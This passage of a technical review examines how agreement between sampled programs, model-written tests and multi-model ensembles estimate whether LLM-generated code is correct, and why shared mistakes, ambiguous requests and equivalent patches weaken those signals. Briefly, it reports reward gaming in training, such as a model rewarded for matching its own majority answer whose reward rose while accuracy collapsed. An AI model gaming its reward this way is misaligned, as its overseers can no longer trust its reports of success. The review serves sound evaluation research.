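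Other measurements give very different figures because they count different things. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) found that 623 of 14,320 generated unit tests (4.4%) failed because the expected result was wrong. The study compared the tests with existing implementations. A model that can read the code can work out its output, so its tests may reproduce a bug instead of exposing it. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that only about half of the tests from a plainly prompted model passed, but the failures include tests that didn't compile.

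*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) had models write the expected outputs from a description of what the code should do. The tests then detected more faults but were still too unreliable to use without a person checking them.

### Do the tests repeat the programs' mistakes?

Some wrong tests do more harm than others, and accuracy doesn't measure the difference. If a model expects the median of [1, 2, 3, 4] to be 17, no program is likely to pass the test, so it affects every group equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. An expected output of 3 rewards programs that make a particular mistake, such as returning the larger of the two middle numbers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues call a test *toxic* if at least one sampled program passes it and the reference solution fails it. Models that wrote less accurate tests also wrote toxic tests more often.

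B4 finds that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, but shared mistakes can still matter because a low average can hide a few harmful matches. Suppose the model adds 97 tests with arbitrary wrong outputs to the faulty median tests. The four wrong programs now pass the 100 wrong tests in only 9 of 400 runs, so $\theta_0$ is about 0.02. CodeT still prefers B by 15 to 12, because no program passes any of the new tests.

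CodeT's failures suggest that a model's programs and tests often share the same misunderstanding. With code-cushman-001, CodeT ranked a wrong group first on 53 HumanEval problems for which the model had written a correct program. The researchers attributed about 80% of these cases to the model misunderstanding the request, and the rest to causes such as ambiguous descriptions and missed edge cases.

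One ambiguous task was to sort a list in an order that depends on "sum( first index value, last index value)". Four programs added up the whole list and passed 138 tests, while three correct programs added only the first and last values and passed 158. Multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests passed gave the wrong group the higher score, 552 to 474. The tests alone would have identified the correct group, so even here the programs and tests did not fail in exactly the same way.

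Using a stronger model's tests improved the results for all four weaker models. This might be because the stronger model makes fewer mistakes or because it makes different ones, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reverses CodeT's idea by discarding tests that disagree with the sampled programs. That removes tests with arbitrary errors, but it could keep a wrong test if many programs contain the same mistake.

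### Choosing a program is not the same as estimating certainty

A score used to choose a program only has to rank the candidates for one request, but a score used to estimate certainty must also be comparable between requests. CodeT's score isn't comparable in this way, because writing every sound median test twice would raise A's score from 30 to 60 without making A more likely to be right.

If all ten samples returned the upper middle value, they would form one group, and CodeT would choose it whatever its score. But those programs would pass only two of the five sound tests. The share of tests passed, 0.4, would then be a useful warning, since the samples would show no disagreement.

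The experiments with CodeT, B4 and S* measured how often the selected program was correct, but not whether a high score meant that it was likely to be correct. B4's main experiments left out problems on which the samples were all correct or all incorrect, because no selection rule can make a difference there. A certainty score is especially useful on those problems, since the user could use it to decide whether to accept the answer.

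B4 assumes that at least one sample is right, so it can't account for the possibility that all of them are wrong. This assumption often fails in Cai's data, where no program passed the available held-out tests in 774 of 1,345 sets of 16 programs for contest-style problems. More sets may lack a correct program, because each was checked with at most eight of these tests.

*Code Is More Than Text* provides the best direct evidence that model-written tests can measure certainty, with an average AUROC of 0.75. This makes them a useful signal but far from a reliable check. Wei and colleagues chose not to use such tests to judge correctness, arguing that they may not capture what the user asked for, especially on harder tasks.

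*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* calls a model *code-test calibrated* if the share of its samples that behave like a given program equals the probability that the program passes a whole test suite written by the model. If 60% of the samples behave like program A, then A should pass 60% of the suites. For such a model, choosing by tests should work no better than choosing by agreement between programs. The paper found that current models are not calibrated in this sense, so their tests carry different information from agreement, but that information isn't necessarily more accurate.

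ExeCRE comes closer to estimating certainty, because it can reject all its candidate programs. It has a model write ten simple, slow programs for a problem and runs them on about 300 inputs. It then estimates how reliable each program is from their patterns of agreement, using a statistical method for combining the judgements of fallible annotators. If the best program scores above a threshold, its outputs on small inputs become the expected outputs of new tests. Otherwise, ExeCRE uses only the public tests.

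The model then uses the new tests to correct its main program. With GPT-5.2, feedback wrongly faulted a correct program 14 times, down from 113 with an earlier correction method. However, the threshold applies to the slow program, so it doesn't directly estimate whether the final answer is right. The statistical method also assumes that the programs err independently once it has accounted for differences between inputs. If most of the ten programs reflect the same misreading of the request, ExeCRE could still use their wrong outputs as the expected ones.

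## Why can a model agree with itself and still be wrong?

Every score based on agreement assumes that right programs behave alike and wrong ones behave differently from one another. *UCoder* (2025), a method for training code models without labelled data, states the assumption as "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse". Right programs behave alike by definition when a request has only one right behaviour. But whether wrong programs differ depends on how models make mistakes, and wrong programs often behave alike too.

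If all ten samples for the median request return the upper middle value, every program is wrong. The entropy, the incoherence and the SDE are still all 0, as they would be for ten correct samples. No formula that uses only the pattern of agreement can distinguish the two cases.

Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the largest group converges on the model's most common behaviour, even if that behaviour is wrong. *CoSPlay* (2026), which chooses programs partly by the size of their group, argues that the largest group converges on the right behaviour as the number of samples grows. But on one problem described by Dai et al., GPT-4o wrote a correct program with probability 0.07, while its most common wrong behaviour had a probability of 0.23. The largest group among a thousand samples would almost certainly be wrong on that problem, so choosing from it would be less reliable than taking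 a single sample.

How much unanimity is worth depends on how often it occurs when the model is wrong. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems, and its samples all agree on 80% of the problems it solves and 30% of those it fails. A unanimous answer is then right with probability

$$\frac{0.6\cdot0.8}{0.6\cdot0.8+0.4\cdot0.3}=0.80$$

If the samples also agreed on 60% of the failed problems, this would drop to 0.67, barely better than ignoring agreement altogether.

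### How often do mistakes coincide?

Wrong answers do sometimes scatter widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards in training, describes a method that treats a model's most common answer as the right one and rewards every answer that matches it. At the start of training, the most common answer was right on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The 8% that were incorrect must all have come from the other 63% of questions, so the most common answer made up at most about 13% of the answers to those questions on average (0.08/0.63).

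Wei and colleagues found much more concentrated errors in code. They sampled six programs per problem from each of two open models, GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B, on the easy problems in LiveCodeBench, and grouped the programs by their outputs on the benchmark's hidden tests. Among problems where at least three of the six programs were wrong, five or six shared the same wrong behaviour in 31% of cases for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. A model can therefore repeat the same mistake even on easy problems.

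In one of their examples, a program must find how many numbers to take from the end of a list to collect every integer from 1 to *k*. For the list [1, 5, 2] and *k* = 2, the answer is 3. Qwen3-8B wrote three programs that looked different but all counted only the numbers between 1 and *k*, which would give 2, so the entropy was zero despite the error.

Wrong programs can also agree on an input without sharing a mistake. In an example from Dong and colleagues, some of seven programs have one bug and some have another. On an input that triggers both bugs, four wrong programs return the same output, which wins the vote. Such coincidences are more likely when few outputs are possible. If the only possible outputs are yes and no, all the programs that are wrong on an input return the same output, although they may differ on other inputs.

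### Adding a second model

If a model's samples share its misconceptions, samples from a different model might reveal them. When Wei and colleagues took three programs from each of two models instead of six from one, the share of problems with a group of five or six matching but wrong programs fell to 6%. A group that large needs at least two programs from each model, so it can form only if both models make the same mistake.

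Part of this drop comes from problems that one of the models could solve, rather than from the models making different mistakes. If one model always solves a problem and the other always fails it, the mixed set contains three wrong programs, so the problem counts towards the total but its largest wrong group can't exceed three.

Wei and colleagues turn the idea into a score called *ensemble semantic entropy*. It averages the behaviour distributions of $L$ models and takes the entropy of the result:

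$$\bar p(s)=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}p_\ell(s),\qquad H_{\text{ESE}}=-\sum_s \bar p(s)\ln\bar p(s)$$

Here $p_\ell(s)$ is the probability that model $\ell$ writes a program with behaviour $s$. To see what the score measures, replace the first $\bar p(s)$ in the entropy by its definition and write $-\ln\bar p$ as $-\ln p_\ell+\ln(p_\ell/\bar p)$. The entropy then splits into two parts:

$$H_{\text{ESE}}=\frac1L\sum_{\ell}H(p_\ell)+\frac1L\sum_{\ell}\sum_s p_\ell(s)\ln\frac{p_\ell(s)}{\bar p(s)}$$

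This is the earlier split into the average spread within a model and the disagreement between models, applied to behaviours. The disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the models' distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, $\ln L$, if no two models share a behaviour.

With the behaviours from the median example (A is correct, B returns the upper middle value and C doesn't sort), two models could give these results:

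| First model | Second model | Average entropy | Divergence | Ensemble entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always B | always C | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| always B | always B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| always A | always B | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 A, 0.3 B, 0.1 C | always B | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.79 |

In the top row, each model is certain and wrong, but they make different mistakes. Each model's own entropy is 0, while their combined score is ln 2 = 0.69, all of it from the divergence between them. If both models always make mistake B, the combined score is 0. If one model is always right and the other always makes mistake B, the score is 0.69, the same as in the top row.

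The last row shows how adding a second model can make the uncertainty estimate worse. The first model alone has an entropy of 0.90, and its largest group is correct. Adding a model that always makes mistake B lowers the entropy to 0.79 and makes B the largest group, with 65% of the probability.

### How much does the second model improve the score?

To test the score, Wei and colleagues again correlated entropy with the share of hidden tests passed. They used twelve programs, either all from one model or six from each of two models. The table gives the correlations with all samples weighted equally. A more negative correlation is better.

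| Pair | Same family | First model alone | Second model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GLM4-9B | no | −0.674 | −0.737 | −0.740 |
| gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3-Coder-30B | no | −0.596 | −0.668 | −0.712 |
| Qwen3-Coder-485B, gpt-oss-120B | no | −0.630 | −0.669 | −0.664 |
| Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B | yes | −0.686 | −0.674 | −0.704 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Qwen3-8B | yes | −0.668 | −0.674 | −0.699 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | yes | −0.669 | −0.596 | −0.675 |

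Wei and colleagues compare each pair of models with the first model in the pair and conclude that combining models from different families helps most. The gains are 0.03 to 0.12 for pairs from different families and 0.01 to 0.03 for pairs from the same family. But in all three pairs from different families, the first model had the weaker correlation. Mixing families has no clear advantage when each pair is compared with its better member. The gains are then 0.003, 0.044 and −0.006 across families, and 0.017, 0.025 and 0.006 within them.

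Gpt-oss-120B, one of the two largest models in the test, gains almost nothing from being paired with the smaller model in its family. The pairing changes the correlation by 0.006, and when samples are weighted by token probability, the pair does very slightly worse than gpt-oss-120B alone. A weaker model from the same family may repeat the larger model's mistakes and add its own, in which case much of the extra disagreement would be poor evidence about the larger model.

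These comparisons are only approximate, because each correlation measures how well entropy predicts the correctness of a different set of programs. Mixing the models' programs also creates some correlation. When one model solves a problem and the other fails, entropy is high and average correctness is moderate, whether or not the score can detect mistakes that both models make. Even so, Wei and colleagues found that ensemble entropy also improved decisions about which answers to accept.

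### Programs by independent authors also fail together

Software engineers studied the same question decades before language models. L. Chen and A. Avizienis proposed *N-version programming* in 1978. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. If each of three versions fails on 1% of inputs and the failures are independent, at least two fail on only about 0.03% of inputs.

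In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, without communicating. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than independence predicts. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations.

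Authors who never communicate can still fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta(z)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen author's program fails on input $z$. Two independently written programs both fail on a random input with probability

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]=(\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2+\text{Var}(\theta)$$

If programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. Suppose half of all programs fail on the same 2% of inputs and the rest are always correct. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs on average, but two fail together on 0.5%, which is 50 times the 0.01% expected under independence. A majority vote among three programs still fails on 1% of inputs on average, the same rate as a single program.

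The same reasoning applies to samples from one model. They are independent, but many will contain the same mistake if the model gives that mistake a high probability.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of programmers. They combined five agent systems with 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

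Most of the shared failures came from one geometric error. Under the specification, programs must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. The error appeared in all three languages and with several agent systems, so changing the language or the agent system did not reliably prevent it.

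Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. No group of three failed on more than 419. These figures are what we would expect if about 18 of the 48 programs shared a mistake affecting roughly 419 inputs, and voting removed almost all failures except those where at least two of the three programs had that mistake.

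### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A broader experiment, by Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used twelve models and 224 contest-style problems of intermediate difficulty. They kept programs that passed three basic tests and checked whether pairs failed the same further tests. If two programs fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ tests independently, the expected number of shared failures is

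$$E_{ij}=\frac{F_iF_j}{T}$$

On average, 66% of pairs had significantly more shared failures than this. The figure rose to 72% for edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Some excess would occur even without a shared misconception, because the formula assumes all tests are equally hard.

Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much of the benefit of voting survives. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time, compared with 90% for a vote among three and 91% among five. This was less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed:

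| Programs in the vote | Share of possible gain, one model | Share of possible gain, different models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Choosing the right pair mattered more than simply using two models. Voting among five programs from gpt-oss-120B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, achieved 0.69 of the possible gain. Changing the prompt, even to request unconventional solutions, made almost no difference. No combination was more reliable than gpt-oss-120B alone, which was fully correct on 98% of the problems where its programs had passed the basic tests.

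These results understate how trustworthy agreement is, because two programs can fail the same test with different outputs. The voting experiment counts both as failures, but an uncertainty score would also count them as disagreeing. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 patterns, although most had the same underlying flaw. A shared flaw distorts an uncertainty score most when it leads to the same wrong output.

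Studies of other tasks measure this more directly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one model was right on 98% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

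Two wrong answers are more likely to match in multiple choice than in code. With four options, they match a third of the time by chance, whereas a program can be wrong in countless ways. Forecasts aren't limited to a few options either, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) still found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some of this correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

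It is unclear whether better models will share fewer mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found that the tests stronger models failed overlapped less with those other models failed. Both findings can be true because the first study compares wrong answers and the second compares failed tests. Accurate models may also err mostly on misleading questions and questions with a wrong answer key, where they would naturally agree.

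### Does training make a model repeat its mistakes?

In theory, a model's agreement with itself should be informative about whether its answer is right, even if the model has only been trained to predict text. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) consider a model whose most common answer has a probability of 70% on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that probability would improve the model's predictions of the training text, so training should already have made that correction if it was easy to learn.

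In tests on trivia and mathematics, models answered each question 50 times at temperature 1. For pretrained models with no further training that answered without reasoning first, the most common answer's share of the 50 was close to the probability that it was right. Many models with further training were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, training to imitate example answers did little damage to calibration, but direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, made it much worse.

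Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how each stage of training affects the variety of a model's answers. They used Olmo 3, an open model family with a released version from each stage. They drew 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings over 15 tasks. The changes are in percentage points of the original model's variety.

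| Training route | Imitating examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Model that answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the variety disappeared before reinforcement learning began. Among the models trained only by reinforcement learning, those rewarded for passing code tests kept 88% of their variety, compared with 99% for those rewarded for following instructions.

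A loss of variety can be harmless for an uncertainty score. If wrong programs disappear because the model now solves the problem, its samples should agree. This accounts for much of the change on code. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct programs, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval and 38% on MBPP. Agreement becomes less useful if the remaining wrong programs become more alike, which these figures don't measure. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the most common of 16 answers was less accurate than a single greedy answer.

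*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) comes closer to measuring whether wrong answers become more alike. It drew 256 answers per question from two small Qwen2.5 models and calculated the entropy over distinct final answers. Entropy fell after reinforcement learning at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the original model almost never solved. On those questions, the trained models often settled on a wrong answer. Such a change makes unanimity less informative, though the study tested mathematical answers, not programs.

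The evidence for code is mixed. *Beyond pass@k* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with tests reliably made programs more correct, but its effect on their similarity varied with the model and the problems. In Valentin and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek R1, known for its heavy use of reinforcement learning, was among the models whose errors were easier to detect. None of these studies groups a model's programs by behaviour before and after training, which would show directly how much the signal changes.

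Rewarding a model for being certain makes its certainty a worse guide to whether it is right. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems, rewarding it either for passing tests or for high confidence in its own tokens. After 100 steps, a token-based measure of entropy had fallen from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21 with the confidence rewards, but only to 0.92 with tests. The confidence rewards improved accuracy early on, but the gains didn't last, and the model's responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to 1,000 or fewer.

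Rewarding agreement can fail in the same way. *Checking the Checkers* cites a case in which a model was trained to match its own majority answer, and its accuracy fell from 44% to 2.4% while its reward kept rising.

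## What if a request has more than one right program?

Disagreement between two programs proves an error only if each input has a single right output, and many requests allow several. Suppose we change the median request to "return a middle element". For [4, 1, 3, 2], a program can now return 2 or 3, because both are in the middle of the sorted list. If five of ten sampled programs return the lower middle element and five return the upper, all ten are right. But two random samples differ on this input with probability 0.5, so the incoherence bound would wrongly put the error at 0.25 or more.

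A weaker form of the argument still works if we know that an input has *k* right outputs. If the samples return more than *k* different outputs, at least one is wrong. For example, [4, 1, 3, 2] has two right outputs, so two different outputs could both be right, but any third must be wrong if they are. Usually we don't know *k*, and it can be very large. A request to put ten independent tasks in any valid order has 3,628,800 right outputs.

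### Why acceptable programs differ

| Source of the difference | Example | Can both programs be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | "Sort the list", with no direction given | Usually only one does what the user meant |
| Several acceptable outputs | "Return a middle element" | Yes |
| Input that the request doesn't cover | The median of an empty list | Yes |
| Randomness | "Shuffle the list" | Yes, and a program can even differ from itself |
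| Side effects | One program also reorders the user's original list | Depends on what the user needs |
| Speed or security | One program takes an hour, the other a second | Depends on what the user needs |

Unclear requests differ from requests that deliberately leave a choice open. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls a request ambiguous if it has two plausible interpretations that require different outputs for some input. For example, "remove duplicate occurrences" could turn [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5] into [1, 3, 5] or [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The user probably wants one of these, so disagreement between programs is a good reason to ask. "Return a middle element", taken literally, has a single interpretation that leaves the choice to the program, so asking would waste the user's time.

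Programs that return the same outputs can still differ in important ways, such as side effects, speed and security. A program that finds the median by sorting the user's list in place returns the right number but changes data that other code may rely on. A database program that pastes a visitor's text straight into a query can return the right rows in every test and still let an attacker run commands.

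Correct programs often differ in speed. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) compared fixes that four models and human developers wrote for the same problems in software projects. Correct fixes differed measurably in speed in up to 42% of 262 cases. Ranking the models by the speed of their fixes nearly reversed their ranking by problems solved.

### How much do unclear requests increase disagreement?

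Yang and colleagues wrote four ambiguous versions of each of 1,304 Python tasks: one with an ambiguous word, one with ambiguous grammar, one with an ambiguous phrase and one with a missing detail. Each model wrote five programs per version. The table gives the share of program pairs in which the two programs passed different tests, for the HumanEval+ tasks and the first 164 BigCodeBench tasks.

| Model | HumanEval+, clear | HumanEval+, ambiguous | BigCodeBench, clear | BigCodeBench, ambiguous |
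|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 6% | 22% | 17% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 17% | 17% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 | 17% | 21% | 13% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 14% | 28% | 23% | 31% |
| CodeLlama | 24% | 39% | 50% | 48% |

Ambiguity usually increased disagreement between programs, but clear requests also produced a lot of it. DeepSeek-V3's programs disagreed as often on clear BigCodeBench requests as on ambiguous HumanEval+ ones. The amount of disagreement therefore doesn't distinguish unclear requests from hard tasks.

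The same study found that ambiguity lowered pass@1 by about seven percentage points on average, but the additional failures were not necessarily all bad programs, because the tests still checked for the original behaviour. One original task asked for the product of a number's odd digits, and a rewritten version asked only for "the product of the digits". The natural reading is to multiply all the digits, which gives 180 for 3526, but the tests require 15.

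Asking a model whether a request is ambiguous worked poorly. Claude 3.5 flagged 97% of the HumanEval+ requests with an ambiguous word, but only 51% of the requests it flagged were ambiguous. With equal numbers of clear and ambiguous requests, flagging every request would have been right 50% of the time.

### Showing the model its earlier answer

In 2024, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed a way to test whether a model's answers to a question vary because several are right or because the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Sharma and David adapted the method from ordinary text to code. The model is given the same question again, with its earlier answer added to the prompt. If it has learned several right answers, the probability of each should stay about the same. If it is guessing, it may use the earlier answer as evidence and repeat it.

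The score is the mutual information between the two answers, which measures how much the second depends on the first. Let $p(i)$ be the probability that the first program belongs to behaviour group $i$, and $q(t \mid i)$ the probability that the second belongs to group $t$ after the model has seen a program from group $i$. Then

$$I=\sum_i p(i)\sum_t q(t\mid i)\ln\frac{q(t\mid i)}{q(t)},\qquad q(t)=\sum_j p(j)\,q(t\mid j)$$

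Suppose three models are each equally likely to return the lower or the upper middle element at first, but respond differently to seeing their earlier program:

| Response to the earlier program | Chance of repeating its behaviour | Entropy of first answer | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Leans towards it | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Always copies it | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

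Entropy doesn't distinguish the three models, but mutual information does. However, a model may copy a program simply because it is in the prompt, even if it would accept the alternative, and this makes legitimate variety look like ignorance. Like the other agreement scores, mutual information is zero when the model makes the same mistake every time.

Sharma and David sampled five programs per problem, prompted the model again with each one, and used symbolic execution to group the results. For GPT-3.5, the correlation between mutual information and the share of tests passed was −0.22 on easy problems and −0.24 on medium ones. For CodeGen, it was −0.17 on easy problems. Their entropy-based score had a stronger correlation with the share of tests passed, at −0.56 for GPT-3.5 on easy problems.

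They suggest that mutual information did worse because the benchmark's requests are unambiguous, so there was little legitimate variety to discount. That would explain why the method had no advantage over entropy, but not why it did so much worse. If all the disagreement came from the model's ignorance, a good measure of that ignorance should still have detected it.

Errors in the calculation may have contributed to the weak correlations. In the paper's example of three wrong CodeGen programs, the mutual information is 2.18, but it can't exceed the entropy of the first answer, which is about 0.005. The example's nine joint probabilities also add up to 1.09 instead of 1. If the experiments used the same calculation, we can learn little about the method itself from those correlations.

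### Asking the user

ClarifyGPT treats disagreement as a reason to ask the user what they meant. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, describe four steps:

1. A model writes some test inputs, and a fuzzer alters them to make many more.
2. The model writes several programs. If they all give the same outputs, ClarifyGPT returns one of them.
3. Otherwise, it groups the programs by output and shows the model one from each group. The model looks for what is unclear in the request and writes questions about it.
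4. ClarifyGPT adds the questions and answers to the request, and the model writes the final program.

With GPT-4, ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of 427 MBPP requests and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people with programming experience answered the questions, and pass@1 rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. That is about 42 more problems solved, or 30% of the flagged ones if the gain came entirely from them.

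However, the people answering could see the tests later used to grade the programs. Real users know what they want but may not have worked out the expected outputs. Pass@1 also rose from 51.5% to 60.2% on a version of MBPP with about 100 tests per problem, so the gain wasn't limited to the tests people had seen.

A later experiment removed this advantage by having a model answer ClarifyGPT's questions using only the examples in the request. Jia, Morris and colleagues reported it in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (2025), an earlier version of *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), which introduced a rival tool called SpecFix. Across three newer models and two benchmarks, pass@1 changed by between −0.6 and +1.2 percentage points. The newer models had less room to improve, but the result suggests that the questions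 help mainly when someone knows the answers.

ClarifyGPT can also ask about requests that are clear. The original median request says to average the two middle values, but ClarifyGPT will still ask questions if even one sampled program returns the upper one. And it asks nothing if every sampled program is based on the same misreading of the request. Ravuri and Amarasinghe traced their system's most confident errors on HumanEval to this kind of misreading.

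### Rewriting the request automatically

SpecFix tries to resolve the ambiguity without asking a user. It checks whether the programs disagree and whether they satisfy the examples in the request. One request in Jia and colleagues' study was to delete "repeating" connections from a network, which could mean deleting every connection that appears more than once or keeping one copy of each. The accompanying example showed that the first meaning was right. All 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 followed the second, so they failed the example even though their entropy was zero.

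SpecFix samples 20 programs and groups them by their outputs. It selects a program from the largest group that passes all the examples. If no group passes, it has the model repair a program from the largest group until it does. It then shows the model the selected program alongside the rejected ones and asks for the smallest change to the request that would rule out the rejected behaviour. For the network request, it added a sentence requiring the program to keep only connections that appear exactly once, and DeepSeek-V3 then solved the task consistently.

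In the latest results, which cover four models on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench, SpecFix changed 43.6% of the requests and raised pass@1 on them by a relative 30.9%. Over all requests, pass@1 rose by 4.09 percentage points, which implies a gain of about nine points on the changed ones. Requests rewritten for one model also improved other models' results by 10.5% on average, so at least some of the rewrites fixed a problem in the request and not just one model's misunderstanding.

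Most of the benefit seems to come from the examples. In the earlier version's test with GPT-4o on HumanEval+, reducing entropy alone raised pass@1 by 0.9%, satisfying more examples raised it by 4.2%, and doing both raised it by 6.8% in relative terms, from 82.0% to 87.6%. An example with an expected output can reveal which behaviour is wrong, whereas reducing entropy alone only commits the model to its most common interpretation.

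Rewriting a request also makes disagreement between programs a less useful warning of errors. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, rewriting requests with SpecFix made the programs agree much more, cutting average entropy from 0.21 to 0.03, but the failure rate fell only from 18% to 12%.

### Grouping programs by what they satisfy

When several outputs are acceptable, we can check whether each output satisfies the request instead of whether the outputs match. For "return a middle element", there are three conditions:

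- The output is in the list.
- At most half of the elements are smaller than it.
- At most half of the elements are larger than it.

Programs that return the lower or the upper middle element satisfy all three conditions, so they belong in one group and the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0. A program that doesn't sort the list and returns 1 for [4, 1, 3, 2] breaks the third condition, so it belongs in another group.

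How well the grouping works depends on which conditions we check. If we check only whether the output is in the list, we group the program that doesn't sort with the correct ones. If we check all three conditions, we can tell whether any given output is right and no longer need an uncertainty score. The method is therefore most useful when we can check some of what the request asks for but not all of it. Even then, it can wrongly group together two programs that break the same condition in different ways.

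*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* groups programs in this way on BigCodeBench, using a fuzzer that analyses the code to find inputs that test the conditions. With GPT-4o-mini, its two distance-based scores, DSDE and SDE, had AUROCs of 0.668 and 0.664, and rank correlations of about −0.33 with the share of tests passed. These scores are somewhat informative, but the paper reports no BigCodeBench results for exact matching or competing scores, so we can't tell whether grouping by conditions improved anything.

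### Comparing changes to whole projects

Coding agents, which use a language model to read files and edit code over many steps, make programs even harder to compare. They usually produce a patch, a set of edits to an existing software project. *Using Semantic Distance* describes its BigCodeBench experiment as the first repository-scale test of this kind of uncertainty score, but Yang and colleagues classify BigCodeBench as a function-level benchmark, so the experiment's results may not carry over to patches that change several files.

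Comparing the text of patches works even less well than comparing the text of short programs. *AgenticRepair* (2026) evaluated an agent that fixed 220 of 300 security flaws, but none of its 298 patches matched the reference patch exactly. On average, the agent's patch and the reference patch had in common only 12% of the lines that either changed. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) studied 619 tasks and collected an average of 45 patches per task that passed the official tests, even after removing near-duplicates.

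Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, define two patches as equivalent if they pass and fail the same tests in the project's suite. All patches that pass every test therefore count as equivalent, including correct patches that are written differently and wrong patches that the tests don't catch. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) examined 50 patches from an agent called RepairAgent and judged 45 correct and five only "plausible", which in program repair usually means that a patch passes the tests but isn't correct.

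Adding tests can expose such patches, but a test that is too specific may reject a correct patch that works differently. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which strengthens benchmark tests, therefore also checks whether the new tests still accept alternative correct solutions. Test results can also be unreliable. *Decided or Open?* (2026) describes archives of patches in which one copy of a program passed and an identical copy failed to compile. Grouping programs by test results would separate the two copies.

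Someone using an agent on a new problem also lacks some of the tests that this definition relies on, because developers usually write the tests that check a fix together with the fix. Until the fix is written, only the project's older tests are available, and patches that handle the new problem differently may all pass them.

Ugare and Chandra tested whether a model could judge equivalence without running the project. The model could search and read the files, and a template required it to trace what each test would do with each patch. This can reveal differences that the patches alone don't show. In one pair from Django, a web framework, both patches appeared to print the last two digits of a year. One of them called `format`, normally a built-in Python function, but the project had its own function with that name, so the call would have crashed.

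On 170 pairs chosen to be difficult, the template raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 78% to 89%. In a second test, the model compared 200 agent-written patches with the reference patches, with 93% accuracy. A measure of text similarity reached 73%, even with its threshold chosen on the same patches. But this test gave the model a correct patch to compare against, which a user wouldn't have.

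An uncertainty score would have to compare several patches without knowing which was right, so mistakes could accumulate. On the difficult pairs, the model wrongly judged 17% of the non-equivalent patches to be equivalent. As with timeouts in symbolic execution, one wrong match can merge two groups. If two groups had five patches each and errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong match among the 25 pairs between them would be about 99%.

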